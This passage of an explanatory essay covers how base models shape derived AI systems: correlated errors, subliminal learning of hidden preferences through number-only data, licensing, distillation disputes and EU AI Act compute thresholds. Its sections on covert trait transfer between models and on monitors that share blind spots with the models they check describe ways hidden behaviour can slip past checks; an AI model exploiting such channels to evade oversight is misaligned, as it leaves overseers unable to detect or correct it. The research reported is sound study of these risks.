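Without the cuts, K3.1 Pro would have gained about 57 points over K3. The cuts removed fewer than ten of them.

The effect was probably small for two reasons. First, Moonshot probably made the cuts late. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the new model has the same base as K3 and differs mainly in its post-training, so the base had already learned whatever was in K3's original data. Second, Moonshot wanted a strong coding model, and exploiting a flaw takes much the same skills as finding and fixing one. A developer can remove facts about a particular virus without making a model worse at most other things, but removing its ability to understand programs would also make it worse at coding.

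DeepSeek's score is a reminder that one maker's restraint does little if a competitor publishes a more dangerous model.

### Errors that spread with the base

The maker of a base model also influences derived models unintentionally, because those models can inherit the base model's mistakes. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) uses the term "algorithmic monoculture" for many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm, by analogy with farmers who all plant the same crop.

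Suppose five employers each use an AI tool to screen job applicants, and each tool wrongly rejects 10% of the qualified ones. If the tools' errors are unrelated, the chance that all five reject the same qualified person is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. If the tools are identical, the chance is 10%. If they are adapted from one base model that makes them all reject the same 6% of qualified applicants, and their other errors are unrelated, the chance is about 6%.

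| Relationship between the tools | Qualified applicants rejected by all five, out of 100,000 |
|---|---|
| Unrelated errors | 1 |
| Same base, different adaptations | About 6,000 |
| Identical | 10,000 |

In all three cases, each employer's tool has the same error rate, so no employer could discover the problem from its own records.

*Picking on the Same Person* (2022) measured this effect by comparing how often people got a bad result from every system with how often that would happen if the systems' errors were unrelated. Sharing training data reliably made the outcomes more alike. Sharing a foundation model had mixed effects that depended a lot on how the researchers adapted it. Companies can therefore avoid some shared errors by adapting a shared model, but not reliably.

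Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that switching to a shared algorithm can make firms' decisions worse overall, even if it is more accurate than anything they would use separately. When firms hiring from the same pool share a ranking, a good candidate whom the first firm overlooked loses the second chance that a separate ranking would give.

The problem also affects companies that use one model to check another. Suppose a coding model puts bugs in 10% of its programs, and the checking model misses 10% of the programs with bugs. Then 1% of all programs get through with a bug. But if the two models share a base and all of its blind spots, the checker may miss every program with a bug, and 10% of all programs would get through with one.

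### Habits that pass through unrelated text

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that one model can pass a preference to another through data that seems unrelated to it, which they called subliminal learning. They told a teacher model that it was obsessed with cats and asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded answers that contained anything but numbers, then fine-tuned a student model on the rest. The student became more likely to name cats as its favourite animal. This worked when the two models had the same base, but generally not when they had different ones.

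A toy example suggests why. Suppose both models start from the same two weights, *w₁* and *w₂*, and training the teacher to be obsessed with cats raised them by 0.2 and 0.1. If the numbers a model writes depend on 3*w₁* + *w₂*, that sum has risen by 0.7 in the teacher. The smallest change that produces the same rise in the student adds 0.21 and 0.07 to its weights, close to the teacher's change. If a model's liking for cats depends on *w₁* + *w₂*, it has risen by 0.28 in the student and 0.3 in the teacher, although the student saw only numbers. In a student with a different base, the numbers would depend on the weights differently, and matching them needn't affect its liking for cats.

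Cloud and colleagues proved more generally that if the teacher and student start from the same weights, a small enough training step on the teacher's output can't move the student away from the teacher.

Later experiments suggest that the effect is fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found it in open models from Alibaba and Google, but not in Meta's Llama 3.1. It was strongest when they used LoRA with a medium rank and disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights.

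The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a user's question. Before training, a Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about favourite animals. After training on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves, it mentioned them in 50.4%. That fell to 12.9% when the researchers tested the model without the system prompt they had used in training. The effect was often stronger if the prompt in both training and testing told the model that it was Claude.

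Nief and colleagues couldn't repeat these tests on OpenAI's models, where the original researchers had found the effect reliably, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works. The evidence from open models suggests that a company that trains every weight, as Cursor does, faces little risk from subliminal learning. A company that uses LoRA on text from a related model could easily miss an inherited habit if it tests the model with a different system prompt from the one in its product.

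### Licences

A licence works only against people who can be identified and who care about breaking it. It therefore does little to stop criminals, but it can affect what companies do.

Moonshot AI (2025) released Kimi K2 under the MIT licence, a short standard text that permits almost any use, with one added condition. Any commercial product that uses the model or a derivative of it must prominently display "Kimi K2" if the product has more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue.

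It isn't clear how far this condition reaches. Duan (2025), in *A new kind of badgeware license?*, asks whether it would apply to someone who used Kimi only to clean a dataset and then trained a separate model on it. Duan also asks what counts as a derivative work, and how to count monthly users when the licence lets people pass the model on under their own terms.

Composer 2 seems to be the kind of product Moonshot had in mind, yet Cursor launched it without mentioning Kimi. Moonshot publicly congratulated Cursor in a post, which Willison reproduces, and said that Cursor used K2.5 through a hosting company, Fireworks AI, as part of "an authorized commercial partnership". A private agreement may therefore have replaced the public terms.

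*moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026) notes that Moonshot wrote a new licence for Kimi K3. Huxiu's *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* (2026) explains that businesses that run or fine-tune the model for others need a separate agreement if they and their affiliates have total yearly revenue above $20 million. A start-up that earns $19 million entirely from serving Kimi owes nothing, but a cloud company with billions in revenue needs an agreement before it earns anything from the model. Companies can still use K3 internally without an agreement.

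Few companies are both in this business and above the limit. SiliconFlow, China's largest independent seller of access to models, had revenue of only about $7.7 million in 2025. Moonshot has discussed revenue shares of up to 30% with Microsoft and DigitalOcean, among others. The licence helps Moonshot bargain with a few large platforms but gives it hardly any control over what people build.

DeepSeek chose another way to make money from an open model. It kept the MIT licence for V4-Pro and raised the peak-time price of its own service by 350%, relying on its low costs to keep customers.

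### The dispute over distillation

OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using their models' answers to build competing models, but the terms are hard to enforce. Requests made to collect training data can look like ordinary use, and the customer may be in another country. Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, is also hard to prove afterwards because the new model can have entirely different weights from the original.

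The American government has made distillation a political issue. In July 2026, it accused Moonshot of copying American technology to make Kimi K3. Researchers saw a lack of evidence for this, and some pointed to K3's technical innovations, according to Shen's *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (2026). On 8 September, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (September 2026).

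In talks in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026). An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

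Distillation is common, and it isn't illegal in itself. Americans also borrow from Chinese developers, as the makers of Olmo 3 and Composer 2 did. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, points to several recent American products built on Chinese open models. The important difference is that the Chinese developers gave permission by publishing those models for others to use.

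The dispute shows that a closed model's terms do little to protect its maker. The maker can detect and block suspicious accounts, but the only sure protection is to keep the model private and give up the revenue from selling access.

### Who is responsible under EU law?

The European Union's AI Act requires the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model to document how it made the model, give information to companies that build on it, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the model could pose a "systemic risk", the provider must also test it for dangers, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act presumes that a model is in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

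The Act doesn't specify when a company that adapts a model becomes a provider. In its guidelines on the Act, the European Commission (2025) proposes treating the adapter as the provider of the new model if the modification took more than a third as much computation as the original training. If the adapter can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP if the original model poses a systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ FLOP if it doesn't.

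Most adaptation falls far below this. Someone would have to train Olmo 3 on about another 1.8 trillion tokens to reach a third of its original training. Fine-tuning it on ten million tokens uses less than a hundred-thousandth of that amount.

Composer 2 is far above the limit. By the earlier estimates, training K2.5's base took about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the limit would be 2 × 10²⁴, and Cursor used about 1.8 × 10²⁵. The test counts only computation that contributes directly to changing the weights, which may exclude generating the attempts in reinforcement learning. Generating them took about a quarter of Cursor's computation, so the rest would still be more than twice that of the original training.

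Cursor might have the additional duties too. K2.5's estimated training computation is below 10²⁵ FLOP, so the Act wouldn't presume that it poses a systemic risk. But the guidelines require a company to count the computation that produced any weights it starts from, which puts Composer 2 above the threshold, at about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A company in this position must notify the Commission, though it can argue that its model isn't among the most advanced.

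Whoever adapts a base model only has to document their own changes. If the base model is open and poses no systemic risk, its maker may be exempt from most documentation duties. In that case, nobody has to give the authorities a full account of how the base model was trained, although its maker must still publish a summary of the training data.

The maker can lose this exemption by putting restrictions in the licence. The Commission's examples of disqualifying terms include requiring a separate commercial licence for particular uses, as Kimi K3's licence seems to do. K2's condition is harder to classify, because the guidelines allow a licence to require credit for the original maker but not to impose restrictions that start at a certain number of users.

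Several companies could also adapt a model in turn without any of them becoming a provider, if each compares its work only with the model it received. For example, if three companies each add 30% to the computation so far, the final model has had 2.2 times as much training as the original.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that the guidelines aren't legally binding, that every case needs its own assessment, and that only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the Act. The Commission will still base its enforcement on the guidelines. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) says the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026.

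### Why computation is becoming a worse test

Regulators like to count computation because developers can estimate it before testing a model. But regulators care about what models can do, and the computation needed for a given ability keeps falling.

If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls sixfold a year, a developer could match a 10²⁵ FLOP model a year later with only 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well below the 10²⁵ threshold. Lowering the threshold at the same pace would keep such models covered, but after two years it would be 2.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about a quarter of what Olmo 3 took, and would apply to universities and small non-profits as well as large companies.

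Distillation makes the problem worse. The Commission's guidelines count the computation used to generate private training text, but not the computation used to train the model that generated it. A small model can therefore gain a lot from a very large one and stay below the computation threshold.

The Commission can decide that a model below the threshold poses a systemic risk because its abilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. It can also change the threshold, and LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review among the Commission's priorities for the year. But according to the same internal note, the Commission gave lower priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk, which it would need if it relied less on computation.

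International agreements that depend on monitoring large computer clusters have a similar weakness. backslashN argues that Anthropic's disclosure about its 2026 models, most of which took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, counts against such proposals. One of them, Plan A, would publish better training methods, on the assumption that inspectors could watch every cluster large enough to use them dangerously. If smaller clusters are enough, publishing the methods would also help people nobody is watching.

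A commenter on the post replies that this depends on how much computation the dangerous abilities need. If Claude Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and newer methods are three times as efficient, matching it would still take 10²⁶ FLOP. That is reassuring for now, but may not be for long. If the requirement fell sixfold each year, it would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about 15 months. If it fell 2.5-fold each year, that would take about two and a half years.

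Frontier models are still easy to identify by the computation used to train them. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, for example, used five times the EU's threshold. But computation limits will increasingly miss models that match last year's frontier, and those models may already be dangerous.

### Is it safer to have only a few base makers?

If only a few companies trained base models, governments would have fewer places to inspect and fewer sets of weights to protect. This matters most for measures that have to happen during pretraining, such as filtering the training data. A rule that covered every base model maker would affect everything built on their models, so governments wouldn't have to find the thousands of companies that adapt them.

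If each maker has a 5% chance each year of letting a very dangerous model leak, the chance of at least one leak in a year is 14% with three makers and 40% with ten. If a single leak is enough to cause a disaster, having fewer makers is better.

The calculation is different for faults that harm only the people who rely on a model. Suppose each maker has a 5% chance each year of a fault that disables every product built on its base, and the products are divided equally among the makers. On average, 5% of products fail each year, however many makers there are. But if there is only one maker, all the products have a 5% chance of failing at once, which is practically impossible with ten makers whose faults are unrelated.

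In practice, the faults of different makers' models would be related, because developers train on much of the same web text and many also train on one another's outputs. Ten makers might therefore provide much less variety than one would expect. Ten small makers may also have less to spend on security than three large ones, which would strengthen the case for having few.

Concentration also gives the remaining makers power over their customers. Windsurf lost most of its access to Claude because of a reported takeover, not any alleged wrongdoing. It could turn to other suppliers, but if only two or three companies made base models, a customer that one of them saw as a competitor might have no other supplier. Those companies would also decide which languages, facts and political views the models handled well.

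Open weights limit the maker's power, but they also remove the main advantage of having few makers, since nobody can withdraw a dangerous model or repair every copy. If most companies adapted the same few open models, their models would share faults that nobody could fix centrally.

The best number of makers therefore depends on the model. For the few models that could cause a catastrophe if they leaked, the case for a small number of closely supervised makers is strong. For the rest, including most of the models that companies adapt today, shared failures and dependence on a supplier are more likely problems, and having more makers would help with both. Treating the two groups differently requires a reliable way to tell them apart, and the amount of computation used to train a model is becoming a worse guide on its own.
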